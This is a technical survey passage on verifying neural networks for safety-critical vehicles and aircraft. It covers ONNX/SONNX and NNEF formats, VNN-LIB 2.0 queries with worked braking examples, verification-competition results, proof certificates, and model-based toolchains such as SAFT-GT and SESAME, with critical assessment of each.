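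Two samples are enough to show this. If the network's errors are 0.1 and −0.1, the bias is zero and the mean squared error is 0.01. If the program then moves each answer another 0.01 away from the truth, the errors become 0.11 and −0.11. The mean squared error rises by 0.0021 to 0.0121, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.0001.

A safe limit uses the mean absolute error instead of the bias. For the weight estimator, the mean absolute error is 0.053 and the bias is 0.017, so this change shrinks the margin from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit programs still pass easily, so the main result stands, but the IEEE 16-bit format becomes borderline because its largest difference is 0.003.

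Valot and colleagues checked the margin only on test samples and did not prove it for all inputs. If the samples are independent, finding no violation in 4,288 of them means, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.07% of similar inputs could still exceed the margin. They leave a proof to later research and suggest that the model description could include a limit on the probability of exceeding ε. They also doubt that the test set is the right sample, because data scientists choose it to test accuracy. Since the comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, engineers could easily generate millions of inputs, including extreme ones likely to cause overflow.

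Programs that convert or optimise ONNX files can introduce errors too. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan tested the ONNX Optimizer, which rewrites a network's graph to make it run faster. They found 15 problems, 14 of them previously unknown, including crashes and losses of accuracy. The problems affected 9 of the optimizer's 47 kinds of rewriting. Valot and colleagues hold that somebody has to review the network before and after conversion unless the converter is qualified or well proven. Comparing f₁ with f₂ covers every conversion in between if engineers calculate f₁ with the original network in its training framework, but it will not reveal an error in the export if they calculate f₁ from the exported ONNX file.

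### A safety-related profile for ONNX

The Safe ONNX working group, or SONNX, aims to close the gaps in the ONNX format. It is part of the ONNX community, and its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA, the University of Minho and the Portuguese company Critical Software. The group is writing a profile, which is a set of restrictions and clarifications for a particular use. Jenn explains in *SONNX* that the profile is meant to satisfy industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the standard. A compliant file should therefore remain an ordinary ONNX file that existing tools can read.

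The work starts with the operators. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public collection of specifications and code from 2026, covers a subset of them. Each operator has an informal specification that explains the operation in words, mathematical notation and examples. It also lists the restrictions on inputs and settings, and shows which are in ONNX and which SONNX adds. People can review this specification, but a program can't use it in a proof.

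The formal specification is written in Why3, a tool that turns statements about programs into logical formulas and passes them to automatic provers. The specification has two levels. At the abstract level, each element of the sum of two matrices is the sum of the two elements in the same position. At the concrete level, a matrix is a single line of numbers in memory, and a loop adds two matrices element by element. The researchers prove that the concrete operator refines the abstract one, meaning that it produces what the mathematical definition requires. Why3 then extracts C code from the concrete level.

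The proof can catch mistakes that are easy to make by hand. In a matrix with two rows and three columns, stored row by row, the last element is at position 1 × 3 + 2 = 5, counting from zero. A programmer who multiplies by the number of rows instead gets 1 × 2 + 2 = 4 and reads the neighbouring element. The program would produce wrong results without an error message. If the operator had to be verified, its proof would fail and the researchers would find the mistake before extracting any code.

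The loop in the C code specifies the order of operations, which ONNX leaves open, but the compiler and processor can still affect rounding. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a related approach in another proof tool, Lean, and uses the same definition of a network for both execution and proof. Its code for graphics processors also remains outside the proof.

A network's description must also define how its operators work together. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes a second line of work from 2026 on whole ONNX graphs. Its abstract level permits any execution order that respects the connections between operators. Its concrete level is a program with one fixed order, and the researchers prove this program correct. The company proposes using the verified operators and graphs as a reference implementation. Manufacturers could run their own, faster code and compare its results with the reference.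 The comparison still needs a margin like ε, because faster code may add the same numbers in a different order.

In *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, students at the University of Minho, tried to verify a complete C implementation of LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that recognises handwritten digits. Their verifier proved all 325 statements about the program, in less than a second each on average. The proof rules out access to memory outside the arrays and shows that the dimensions of each layer's output fit the next layer. It does not show that the convolutions calculate the right numbers, which the students list as future work along with rounding. When proving the whole network, they replaced each operator's code with a contract, so the result depends on separate proofs that the operators meet their contracts.

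The profile itself does not appear to be finished. Jenn's talk at a 2026 design conference covered the group's objectives, methods and initial results, and Critical Software describes its work as helping to define the profile. A project starting now can use the published operator specifications but cannot yet claim compliance with a released SONNX standard.

### NNEF and OMG's planned format

Gauffriau and colleagues started instead from the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF), published by the Khronos Group, an industry standards body. NNEF stores the graph in a readable text file and the weights in separate files, whereas ONNX stores its graph in a binary form that people can read only with a tool. Each line of the NNEF text is one instruction with all its settings. For max pooling, the line gives the padding for each side, so a reader can see the difference between Keras and PyTorch.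 The text also helps with certification, because a reviewer can trace each piece of generated code back to a line of the description.

NNEF does not explicitly state the orders in which a program may execute the instructions. Gauffriau and colleagues specify these orders with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token means a result is available, and an instruction can run once all its inputs have tokens. If two branches of a network do not depend on each other, the Petri net allows either to run first.

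Gauffriau and colleagues also extend NNEF so that engineers can divide a network between several processors. Aviation standards require this division to be explicit, because software and custom hardware follow different development processes. Each part has its own description, with added instructions for sending and receiving results between parts. They argue that the parts together behave like the original network.

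The method was tested on an Nvidia Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor, using a network in three parts and 100 random inputs. The outputs differed from those of a PyTorch version by about 0.0000001 on average. This difference could not be eliminated because the convolution algorithm PyTorch had used could not be identified. Execution time was a bigger problem. It ranged from 16 to 54 milliseconds over ten runs, although the program contained no branches that could explain the variation. A description of the network can determine its outputs, but whether an obstacle message arrives within 0.3 seconds also depends on the hardware.

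Gauffriau and colleagues acknowledge that NNEF has a small community and few tools. One of them, Pagetti, later worked with Valot on the helicopter experiment, which used ONNX because training frameworks widely support it. For an aviation project today, ONNX with the additional detail that SONNX is preparing seems more practical than NNEF, which is clearer but which few tools can read.

OMG is planning another format. Its article *Making Neural Networks Portable, and other opportunities for AI standards* describes a request for proposals named PINN (Portability and Interoperability of Neural Networks). The article dates the request to March 2015, presumably an error for 2025, since companies had until the end of September 2025 to express an interest. The planned standard would cover the layers of a convolutional network, their connections, the activation functions and the weights, as well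 as systems in which several networks work together.

OMG argues that developers cannot move a trained network between frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch without recreating and retraining it. This overstates the problem, because the helicopter networks moved from Keras to C code with their weights intact, although one needed a lot of manual work. OMG mentions ONNX and NNEF but considers them not comprehensive enough for full portability. The article does not specify which elements they lack, nor does it discuss overflow, rounding or the order of operations. Unless the proposals deal with these, two programs could produce different results from the same PINN file.

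## How are a network's properties passed to verification tools?

An ONNX file defines what a network computes but not what requirements its output must meet, so an engineer must also give the verifier a verification query. The query specifies a range of inputs and an output that must never occur. The verifier searches the range for an input that produces this output. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If the verifier finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample.

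### A query worked by hand

Suppose a supplier offers the makers of the invented vehicle a tiny learned component that sets the strength of braking. Its single neuron takes the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and computes a braking level y:

y = max(0, v − 0.5d)

The safety engineer requires a level above 4 whenever the obstacle is at most 10 metres away and the speed is between 10 and 15 metres per second. The forbidden output is therefore "y at most 4". A simple verifier replaces each input with its range and works forwards:

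- 0.5d lies between 0 and 5.
- v − 0.5d lies between 10 − 5 = 5 and 15 − 0 = 15.
- This range is entirely positive, so taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing, and y also lies between 5 and 15.

No number in that range is at most 4, so the query is unsatisfiable. Three lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many combinations of distance and speed, which testing cannot do. If the engineer had required a level of at least 6, the answer would have been a counterexample, because y is only 5 at 10 metres and 10 metres per second.

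Interval bounds never exclude a value that can occur, but they can be much too wide. Suppose the network has two neurons, a = max(0, v − 0.5d) and b = max(0, v − 0.5d − 1), and outputs a − b. Over the same inputs, a lies between 5 and 15 and b between 4 and 14, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −9 and 11. The output is actually always 1, because b always equals a − 1 over these inputs. The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the input region into smaller boxes. With d and v each split into 11 parts, the lower bound on the output is above 0 in all 121 boxes.

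Dividing the input ranges is impractical for a 640 × 480 colour image, which has 921,600 input values. Better verifiers bound each neuron by linear expressions in the inputs, which preserve the connection between a and b and give exactly 1 here. They can also treat a neuron whose range includes zero as two separate cases, because max(0, z) is linear on each side of zero. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in this annual competition combine linear bounds with this case splitting and run on graphics processors.

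### The same query in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB is the common language for these queries. In version 2.0, after a line that gives the language version, the braking query looks like this:

```
(declare-network brake
    (declare-input X real [1,2])
    (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 10.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 10.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 15.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 4.0))
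```

X is a tensor with one row and two columns, for distance and speed, and Y holds the braking level. Each operator comes before its arguments. The verifier checks whether any X makes all five assertions true. The last assertion describes the violation, so the engineer hopes for the answer "unsatisfiable". If the engineer enters the requirement itself, a braking level above 4, the verifier will return a harmless input as an apparent counterexample.

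The file does not record that X[0,0] is a distance or that it is in metres. If the supplier exports the network with the speed in the first column, both files are still valid, but the verifier checks speeds of 0 to 10 and distances of 10 to 15. The braking level then lies between 0 and 5, and the verifier reports a counterexample even though the network meets its requirement. With another network, the same mistake could lead the verifier to prove a property other than the required one.

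### What version 1.0 lacked

Version 1.0 had only assertions, in which names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* finds four faults in it:

| Missing from version 1.0 | Consequence | Remedy in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal syntax | Verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language | A grammar, with a shared parser and type checker |
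| Expressive power | A query could cover only one network with one input and one output | Declarations for several networks, inputs, outputs and hidden nodes |
| Types | Engineers could not specify which kind of number the verifier should reason about | A number type and a shape for every input and output |
| Formal semantics | Nobody could prove that a verifier interpreted queries correctly | A mathematical definition of when a query is satisfiable |

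Declaring several networks is useful even when an engineer has only one. To check that the braking level never falls as the speed rises, the engineer declares the network twice in the query, marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first, and gives both copies the same distance but different speeds. The property is violated if the level is lower at the higher speed. To compare a retrained detector with the old one, the engineer uses "isomorphic-to", which declares that two networks have the same graph but different weights. The verifier can then search for an image in which the old detector reports an obstacle and the new one doesn't. Both markings let the verifier transfer bounds from one network to the other, which saves work. Under version 1.0, engineers had to merge the networks into one ONNX file first, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

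A declaration is only an interface, so its names need not match those in the ONNX file, and engineers can usually export a network again without changing the query. Hidden nodes are an exception, because to constrain an intermediate result the engineer must give its exact name in the ONNX file, and a new export may change that name.

### The network theory and real-valued queries

The meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on a network in a separate ONNX file. ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, so the definition of VNN-LIB refers only to a "network theory", which lists what a model format must supply. The list includes the format's number types, a way to refer to a node's output, a test of whether a model has the declared shapes, and a function that gives each model its mathematical meaning. If ONNX gains a new number type, the network theory for that ONNX version needs updating,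 but the query language doesn't.

This separation protects the language, but somebody still has to write a function that defines what a model means in a particular ONNX version. Until then, two verifiers can both follow the VNN-LIB standard and still disagree about, for example, the padding in max pooling. The standard also requires a verifier to report an error if the networks in one query use different operator-set versions, so comparing an old detector with a newly exported one may require converting one of them first.

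Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, but the vehicle's processor rounds. By declaring the type "real" in the braking query, the engineer lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the actual program. To check the rounded computation, the engineer declares "float32" instead. Engineers are not allowed to use both types in one query.

In the braking example, rounding hardly matters. The level is at least 5 and the limit is 4, so a program whose output differs from the ideal network's by less than 1 also complies. An engineer can include such a margin in the property by forbidding "y at most 4 + ε", where ε is the largest difference between the outputs of the network and the program. The proof then covers the program too, provided that ε bounds the difference for every input in the region, not only for test samples.

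The designers have also written the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its syntax, types and semantics are consistent. Developers can use the Agda version as a starting point for proving that a verifier is correct, but it does not prove this by itself.

### CAISAR: one specification for many verifiers

VNN-LIB has no loops, so a query that sets a lower and upper bound on every value in a 640 × 480 colour image needs 1,843,200 comparisons. People therefore use programs to generate such queries. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents one called CAISAR, which builds on Why3, the proof tool that the SONNX researchers use for their operators. The engineer writes a short specification in Why3's language, in which a network is a function that can appear in a formula. CAISAR translates the specification for nine verification tools, including winners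 of VNN-COMP.

One published example, nine lines long, loads two networks with five inputs each and requires their first outputs to differ by at most 0.125 whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1. Engineers could use the same pattern to compare a network with its compressed version. Another example passes one network's output to a second network and checks the final classification for every sample in a data file when the sample's values change slightly.

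Verifiers that accept only one network cannot read such specifications directly, so CAISAR edits the graph. For the comparison, it can build a network that contains both originals and subtracts their outputs, so the query only has to limit one output. People who prepare benchmarks have long made such edits by hand. In a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, the permitted output depends on the input, so the developers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Automatic editing is less error-prone, but the verifier still checks a network that nobody will deploy, which is also the objection to merged files. CAISAR should need to edit less if verifiers come to support several networks in one query.

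### The gap between metres and network inputs

Training teams usually scale a network's inputs, often in a separate program. Alberti and colleagues call the resulting difference between the specification and what the verifier checks an "embedding gap". Suppose the braking network's developers divide distances by 100 and speeds by 30. The correct input ranges are then 0 to 0.1 for distance and one third to 0.5 for speed. An engineer who enters the original ranges of 0 to 10 and 10 to 15 instead checks the network for obstacles up to a kilometre away and speeds of 300 to 450 metres per second.

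Vehicle, a specification language, addresses this gap. The engineer states the property in physical quantities and includes the scaling in the specification, and a compiler derives the query on the network's inputs. Alberti and colleagues consider Vehicle promising, but point out that such languages also need to compile to a wide range of verifiers.

A specification can describe only the scaling its author knows about. If a programmer later changes the divisor for speeds from 30 to 50, the proof about the network still holds. But at 10 metres and 10 metres per second, the network now receives 0.1 and 0.2 and outputs a braking level of 1, below the required 4. The scaling therefore needs the same version control as the weights.

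Cameras pose a harder problem, because no simple formula converts "an obstacle 30 metres ahead" into pixels. One VNN-COMP benchmark instead uses a generator network, which takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings and produces an image of a vehicle ahead. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the original distance. Of 21 such queries, the best verifiers proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. An engineer might add fog as a sixth input, but the proof would still cover only the images that the generator can produce.

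Another benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a real room to calculate how each pixel changes when the camera moves. The winning tool solved 99 of 100 queries, but the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Which networks verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same ONNX files and VNN-LIB queries, on computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 participating teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 the organisers ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks, all of which included queries in VNN-LIB 2.0, although tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not recognise something in the newer format.

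The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. "Solved" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample. One benchmark of very small networks for classifying sentences contributed 1,080 of these queries. Without it, the rate is 91%. Individual benchmarks vary more:

| Benchmark | Network | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
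| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million parameters | 177 of 200 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | Reduced detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters evidently does not determine how hard a network is to verify. All the queries about the largest network were solved, but some of them change only a single pixel. The transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as that network, but their operations are harder to bound. The transformers' proposers also removed the queries that a simple method could solve. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing verifiers, but they don't predict how many queries about a new detector a verifier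 would solve.

The YOLO benchmark is the closest to the invented vehicle's detector. Each query takes one image, allows small changes to its pixels, and requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object with sufficient confidence. The winner proved 66 of these queries and found no counterexamples. Verifiers could not have attempted this problem a few years ago, but the images have less than a hundredth as many pixels as a 640 × 480 image.

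### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and may be wrong. In the 2026 main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 1 for the winner. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The organisers do this with a fixed version of ONNX's runtime and require the input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims to have proved the property.

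A false proof is much harder to detect, since it can be exposed only if somebody finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, whereas the winner proved 123. ACT received no penalty, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may use a much better method for transformers, or it may have a bug, and the competition results don't show which. To test for such bugs, other benchmarks contain counterexamples that their creators have hidden.

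The runner-up, Vibecheck, makes the question more pressing because its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It scored within 3% of the winner and had no recorded wrong answers. A safety engineer would still want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the tool's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for every "unsatisfiable" answer as a long-term goal for the competition.

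*TorchLean* shows how this can work. An outside verifier, the producer, does the difficult search and hands over a certificate, which contains the bounds it found for each step of the network. A checker written in the proof assistant Lean then goes through the certificate. For a network graph G, a property Φ and a certificate C, the aim is a theorem of this form:

if check(G, Φ, C) = true, then Φ holds for the function that G defines

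A certificate for the braking query might give 5 to 15 as the bounds for both v − 0.5d and y. The checker repeats the arithmetic and confirms that 5 is more than 4. If a faulty producer gave bounds of 6 to 15, the checker would calculate that 10 − 0.5 × 10 is only 5 and reject the certificate. The engineer therefore doesn't have to trust the producer, whatever method or hardware it uses.

So far, however, checked proofs are weaker. On 30 queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits, the producer established 13 properties, but the methods that Lean checks established only 6. Even those 6 rely on a Python program that converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and on ordinary floating-point arithmetic that Lean cannot examine. *TorchLean* also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is slow. One step in the search for a stable controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch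 and 1,212 seconds with the exact model.

### What happens to the fog limit

The safety engineer's limit, at most 3.3% misses in foggy encounters, cannot pass through VNN-LIB intact:

| Part of the requirement | What a query can express |
|---|---|
| "In fog" | A range for each pixel value, for example around one recorded foggy image |
| "Obstacle" | The class and position in that image's label |
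| "Misses" | A condition on the raw outputs, such as no matching box above a confidence threshold |
| "Encounter" | One image, or several copies of the network for several images |
| "At most 3.3%" | Nothing |
| The radar's failure rate and its independence from the detector | Nothing |

Properties of a whole encounter can be expressed as queries, but awkwardly. In Pai's aircraft system, 7 or more misses in 12 images count as a failure. A query could declare 12 copies of the network and list the 792 ways to choose 7 of the 12 images, with a violation if the network misses all 7 images in any one choice. A program could generate this query, but no VNN-COMP result suggests that a verifier could solve it for a realistic detector.

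The percentage is a more fundamental problem. A query can establish only whether there is an input that causes a given behaviour. It cannot count such inputs or weight them by how often they occur. Even if somebody managed to describe all foggy images, a query could show only that the detector misses an obstacle in at least one of them, which the team already knows from its tests. The machine-learning engineer can prove only a different property, such as that the detector still finds the obstacle in one particular foggy image after small changes to the pixels. Most work on verifying networks has concentrated on this property, called local robustness.

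### What a proof changes in the fault tree

The fault tree needs a probability for event D, which in Pai's formula is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. If a verifier has proved that the network is right throughout a region of the input space, all the errors lie outside that region, so the failure probability is at most the probability that an input falls outside it.

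This can be a strong result for a component with few inputs. If the braking component is installed in the vehicle and 99.9% of encounters fall within the proved ranges of distance and speed, the safety analyst may assign a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 to the event "the network sets too low a braking level", without estimating an error rate from tests. Wrong distance measurements, a changed scaling and a faulty program remain separate events in the tree because the proof does not cover them.

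The same argument is of almost no use for the camera's detector. A new image lies within the proved region around a recorded one only if all 921,600 values are close enough. At a tolerance of one brightness step out of 255, camera noise alone would usually put a second photograph of the same scene outside that region. The proved regions therefore cover practically none of the images the camera will deliver, and D stays at 1 in 100. The analyst can still use the proof for a narrower claim, for example that changes of at most one brightness step cannot turn the detection in that recorded image into a miss.

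Engineers can also run the query for many test images and report how many proofs succeed. Ladner and colleagues give such figures for a network that classified 83.5% of 10,000 images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% would keep their correct classification under changes of up to 2/255 in each value, and another 6.6% of the queries timed out. The true share is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but its range is 60.3% to 74.6%, so these results don't show which network is more robust. A cautious analyst counts every timeout as a failure. The figure describes only robustness to small changes on that test set, so it can't replace the miss rate in fog.

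### Returning the result to the design model

A counterexample from a verifier is a list of numbers, which the engineers have to translate back into physical quantities. For the stricter requirement of a braking level of at least 6, these might be a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second. The engineers should then run the vehicle's actual program on this input, in case the violation comes from the verifier's idealised arithmetic. They also need to check whether the input can occur in practice. This is easy for a distance and a speed but harder for an image, which may contain a pattern of pixels that no camera would produce.

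If the input is realistic, the requirement in the design model is violated and the safety analyst has a new triggering condition to assess. One counterexample does not give its probability. To limit it, the engineers can divide the region and repeat the query:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Lowest braking level | Result for "at least 6" | Share of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | 0 to 10 | 11 − 5 = 6 | Proved | 80% |
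| 10 to 11 | 0 to 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Proved | 16% |
| 10 to 11 | 8 to 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Counterexample | 4% |

If encounters are spread evenly over the region, the component brakes too weakly in at most 4% of them. The exact share is 2%, because half of the third box is safe. The analyst can enter the 4% bound in the fault tree immediately. The architect can add the two proved boxes to the component's contract as assumptions and have ordinary software apply full braking in the third box.

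A timeout in one of the boxes would have the same effect on the fault tree as a counterexample, since the analyst cannot rule out errors in that box. The design model should still distinguish between them, because a counterexample requires changing the network or its permitted conditions, while a timeout may need only a smaller box or a faster computer.

"Proved" can also mean different things. The tool SobolBox reports that a property holds if its search finds no violation, and its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. Two other tools in the competition offer methods with only probabilistic guarantees. If the design model records just "verified", the safety analyst may mistake a search that found no violation for a proof. The model's entry therefore needs to name the verifier and its method, the number type, and the exact network file, scaling and query.

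## What have linked tools achieved, and what would a certifier accept?

Researchers have built toolchains that automatically pass each program's output to the next. Four recent ones have been used to analyze attacks on a quadcopter, run simulation tests from SysML, automate a proof about avionics software, and monitor search-and-rescue drones. Only the search-and-rescue drones contain a learned component, and that project monitors the component but doesn't prove anything about it. A certifier would also need a reason to trust each program in a chain. The aviation standard for learned components was still a draft in mid-2026.

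### SAFT-GT: adding attacks to a fault tree

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a toolchain for systems that reconfigure themselves during operation. The paper's example is a quadcopter that can switch software components on and off, for instance to abandon a mission and fly home. Each change can introduce software with new weaknesses, so the toolchain repeats the analysis afterwards.

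A safety engineer first writes a fault tree by hand. For the hazard "drone crashes into a person", one of the causes is that control messages get lost. The engineer marks this as something an attacker could bring about, and states what kind of attack it would take, in this case one that severely reduces availability. Someone also has to enter which computer each component runs on. The programs then do the following:

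1. Query the running system to find out which components exchange messages.
2. List the software libraries that the components use, with their versions.
3. Search public databases for known vulnerabilities in those libraries and build attack trees from them.
4. Attach each attack tree to the fault tree wherever its effect matches the engineer's description.
5. Translate the combined tree for Storm, a model checker, which calculates the mean time until the hazard occurs.

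One match is a flaw in an old version of the messaging library Fast DDS that lets an attacker flood a device with traffic. A database entry this specific doesn't fit directly under "messages get lost", because the steps between them are missing. Pekaric and colleagues wrote such steps by hand, as fragments that others can reuse.

The test system had 21 software nodes and 77 relevant vulnerabilities. The largest fault tree grew from 33 nodes to 1,845, which would be impractical to draw by hand, although part of the growth came from text searches that are prone to false matches. A complete run took about 860 seconds, including 553 to build the attack trees, 274 to list the libraries and 25 to combine and analyse the largest tree.

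The mean times are less convincing. SAFT-GT takes a published score s for how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability and converts it into a rate:

λ = −ln(1 − s) / 30 days

A score of 10% gives a mean time of 285 days. But Pekaric and colleagues introduce the score as a probability over the first 12 months after disclosure, which would make the mean time nine and a half years.

Their published example also uses a probability as a rate. The fault tree gives a damaged rotor a probability of 0.7, but the version for Storm gives it a rate of 0.7, in a calculation where the attack rates are per second. The rotor would then fail after 1.4 seconds on average, and a new vulnerability with a score of 10%, whose rate is 0.00000004 per second, would make no visible difference to the result. The numbers are only illustrative, but Storm accepts the file without reporting an error, just as the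 fault tree program earlier accepted a miss rate per image in place of one per encounter.

Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to combine random failures with deliberate attacks. They advise engineers to ignore the absolute value of the mean time to failure and watch how it changes. They write that a falling value indicates a more secure state. However, a shorter mean time to failure means that the hazard is expected sooner.

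Seven researchers at a workshop about the toolchain rated it after seeing presentations, but did not use it. Six considered the overall approach relevant or very relevant. One considered it applicable, and the other six were neutral. The toolchain seems most useful for finding paths from a software flaw to a physical hazard for a safety engineer to examine.

### Running tests from the design model

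Engineers who specialise in one part of a system often simulate it in their own tool, such as Simulink. The method in *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (Marley and Ji, 2026) lets a systems engineer write tests in SysML, run them on such a simulation and store each verdict in the SysML model, linked to the requirement. The simulation is exported through the Functional Mock-up Interface, an open standard for exchanging simulations.

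Marley and Ji's simulation contains a small state machine and multiplies a signal by five, up to a maximum of 25. An input of 3 should give 15, and an input of 6 should give 25. If the output is already at 25 in the second case, it won't change, and a test that waits for a change will never finish, so they check the value after a set time. Most earlier work with SysML compared numbers with limits and could not test order or timing. For the invented vehicle, a test of this kind could check that the simulated controller brakes within 0.1 seconds of an obstacle message.

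Marley and Ji tried the method in two SysML tools, Magic Systems of Systems Architect and Rhapsody, and checked the results against 19 needs they had drawn up with three practitioners. The method met 18 of the needs in the first tool and 17 in Rhapsody. Neither tool could create a test directly from a requirement, and Rhapsody could not save results in the model during a run.

Moving the tests between the tools also took manual work. Rhapsody would not compile test cases that contained timeouts, so Marley and Ji moved the timeouts into a separate state machine. The problem arose because the first version of SysML has no standard for executing models, and each vendor's tool executes them differently. Marley and Ji expect similar problems with SysML v2 because it has no such standard either.

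An exported simulation does not give exactly the same numbers as the original. Engineers therefore need a tolerance when they compare the two, as they do when they compare a trained network with the program in the vehicle. The tests also cover only the chosen inputs, so a pass is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Choosing a design that a program can verify

In *Towards Verifiability-Aware Variability Modeling using SysML v2 for Security- and Safety-Critical Avionics*, Kausch, Pfeiffer and colleagues produce proofs for a component that sends messages from an aircraft over a data link in order of priority. One of its 18 requirements is that no message may wait forever (starve), even if an attacker floods the link. Testing cannot establish this, because a message that has waited for an hour might still go out in the next second.

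The group modelled two designs in SysML v2. One is a single component with one state machine. The other has 36 components on five levels: 13 abstract specifications, 10 components with state machines and 13 that combine other components. At each level, the more detailed components must refine the specification above them. These refinement requirements produced 27 theorems, which the proof assistant Isabelle checked automatically. Because refinement carries over from level to level, the results combine into a final theorem that four schedulers working together satisfy the requirement.

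Kausch and colleagues chose the 36-component design because a program could verify it. They report that the single-component design would take much more effort to verify, but give no figure. They also don't say how long it took to divide the component into 36 parts, which is work for specialists. The study therefore shows that the proof can be automated, but not whether this saves time overall.

Comparing designs by how easily they can be verified is still a good idea. Engineers cannot divide a neural network in the same way, because its layers have no requirements of their own. But they can make an ordinary component beside the network responsible for the critical property, as in the lidar safety layer that brakes when the learned detector misses an obstacle.

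### Dependability identities that run on drones

The Digital Dependability Identity described earlier is a package of safety information that travels with a component. The European project SESAME turned it into software that runs during operation. In Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, three drones search for people after a disaster, using a small neural network to find them in camera images. Several monitors estimate how far each drone can be relied on:

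| Monitor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| SafeDrones | The probability that the battery, processor or rotors fail |
| SafeML | How far recent images differ statistically from the training images |
| DeepKnowledge | The activity of neurons inside the person detector |
| SINADRA | The risk that the drone has missed a person |
| Security monitor | Whether alerts from the network match the steps of a known attack |

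SafeDrones, an earlier prototype from 2022, extends the fault tree by letting a basic event contain a Markov model instead of a fixed probability. The monitor updates this model with measurements from the drone, so a hot battery raises the probability of the top event during the flight.

Another program combines the monitors' results using conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), which work like contracts with several grades of guarantee. Depending on its reliability and the precision of its position estimate, a drone may take on extra tasks, continue, hold its position, return to base or land immediately. If one drone has to stop, the others can take over its area.

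In one trial, a drone's battery overheated after 250 seconds and its charge dropped from 80% to 40%. Without SESAME, the drone returned for a new battery, whereas with SESAME it finished the mission after about 510 seconds. Nikolaou and colleagues report that availability rose from 80% to 91% and count this as a gain in safety. But the drone was allowed to fly until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, which happened at about the time the mission ended. If the estimate was right, nine out of ten drones in that condition would have failed by then. The extra availability came from accepting more risk, and a certifier would ask whether the drone was flying over people.

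The trial of the person detector is also hard to interpret. At high altitude, the monitors' uncertainty exceeded the threshold of 90%, so the drone flew lower. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and the detector's accuracy was 99.8%. Nikolaou and colleagues give no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The detector was wrong only 0.2% of the time at the lower altitude, so the 75% is not a probability of error and a safety engineer could not put it into a fault tree.

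In the last trial, false messages drew a drone off its course. The security monitor detected the attack, and a neighbouring drone helped it land safely without GPS. This is a useful demonstration of tools working together, but one attack is not enough to estimate how often the monitor misses attacks or raises false alarms.

### How much the studies establish

| Toolchain | Test | Learned component | Comparison |
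|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT-GT | Quadcopter with 21 software nodes | None | None; seven researchers gave opinions |
| SysML test cases | One small simulation | None | The same method in a second tool |
| SysML v2 with Isabelle | 36 components, 27 theorems | None | A second design, effort not measured |
| SESAME | Three drones | Person detector | Flights with and without the monitors |

In all four cases, the developers tested their own tools. None compared the toolchain with engineers doing the same analysis by hand, so none measured the hours saved or the mistakes avoided. A fair trial would give two teams the same design with planted errors, such as an undeclared shared power supply, and record which errors each team found and how long it took.

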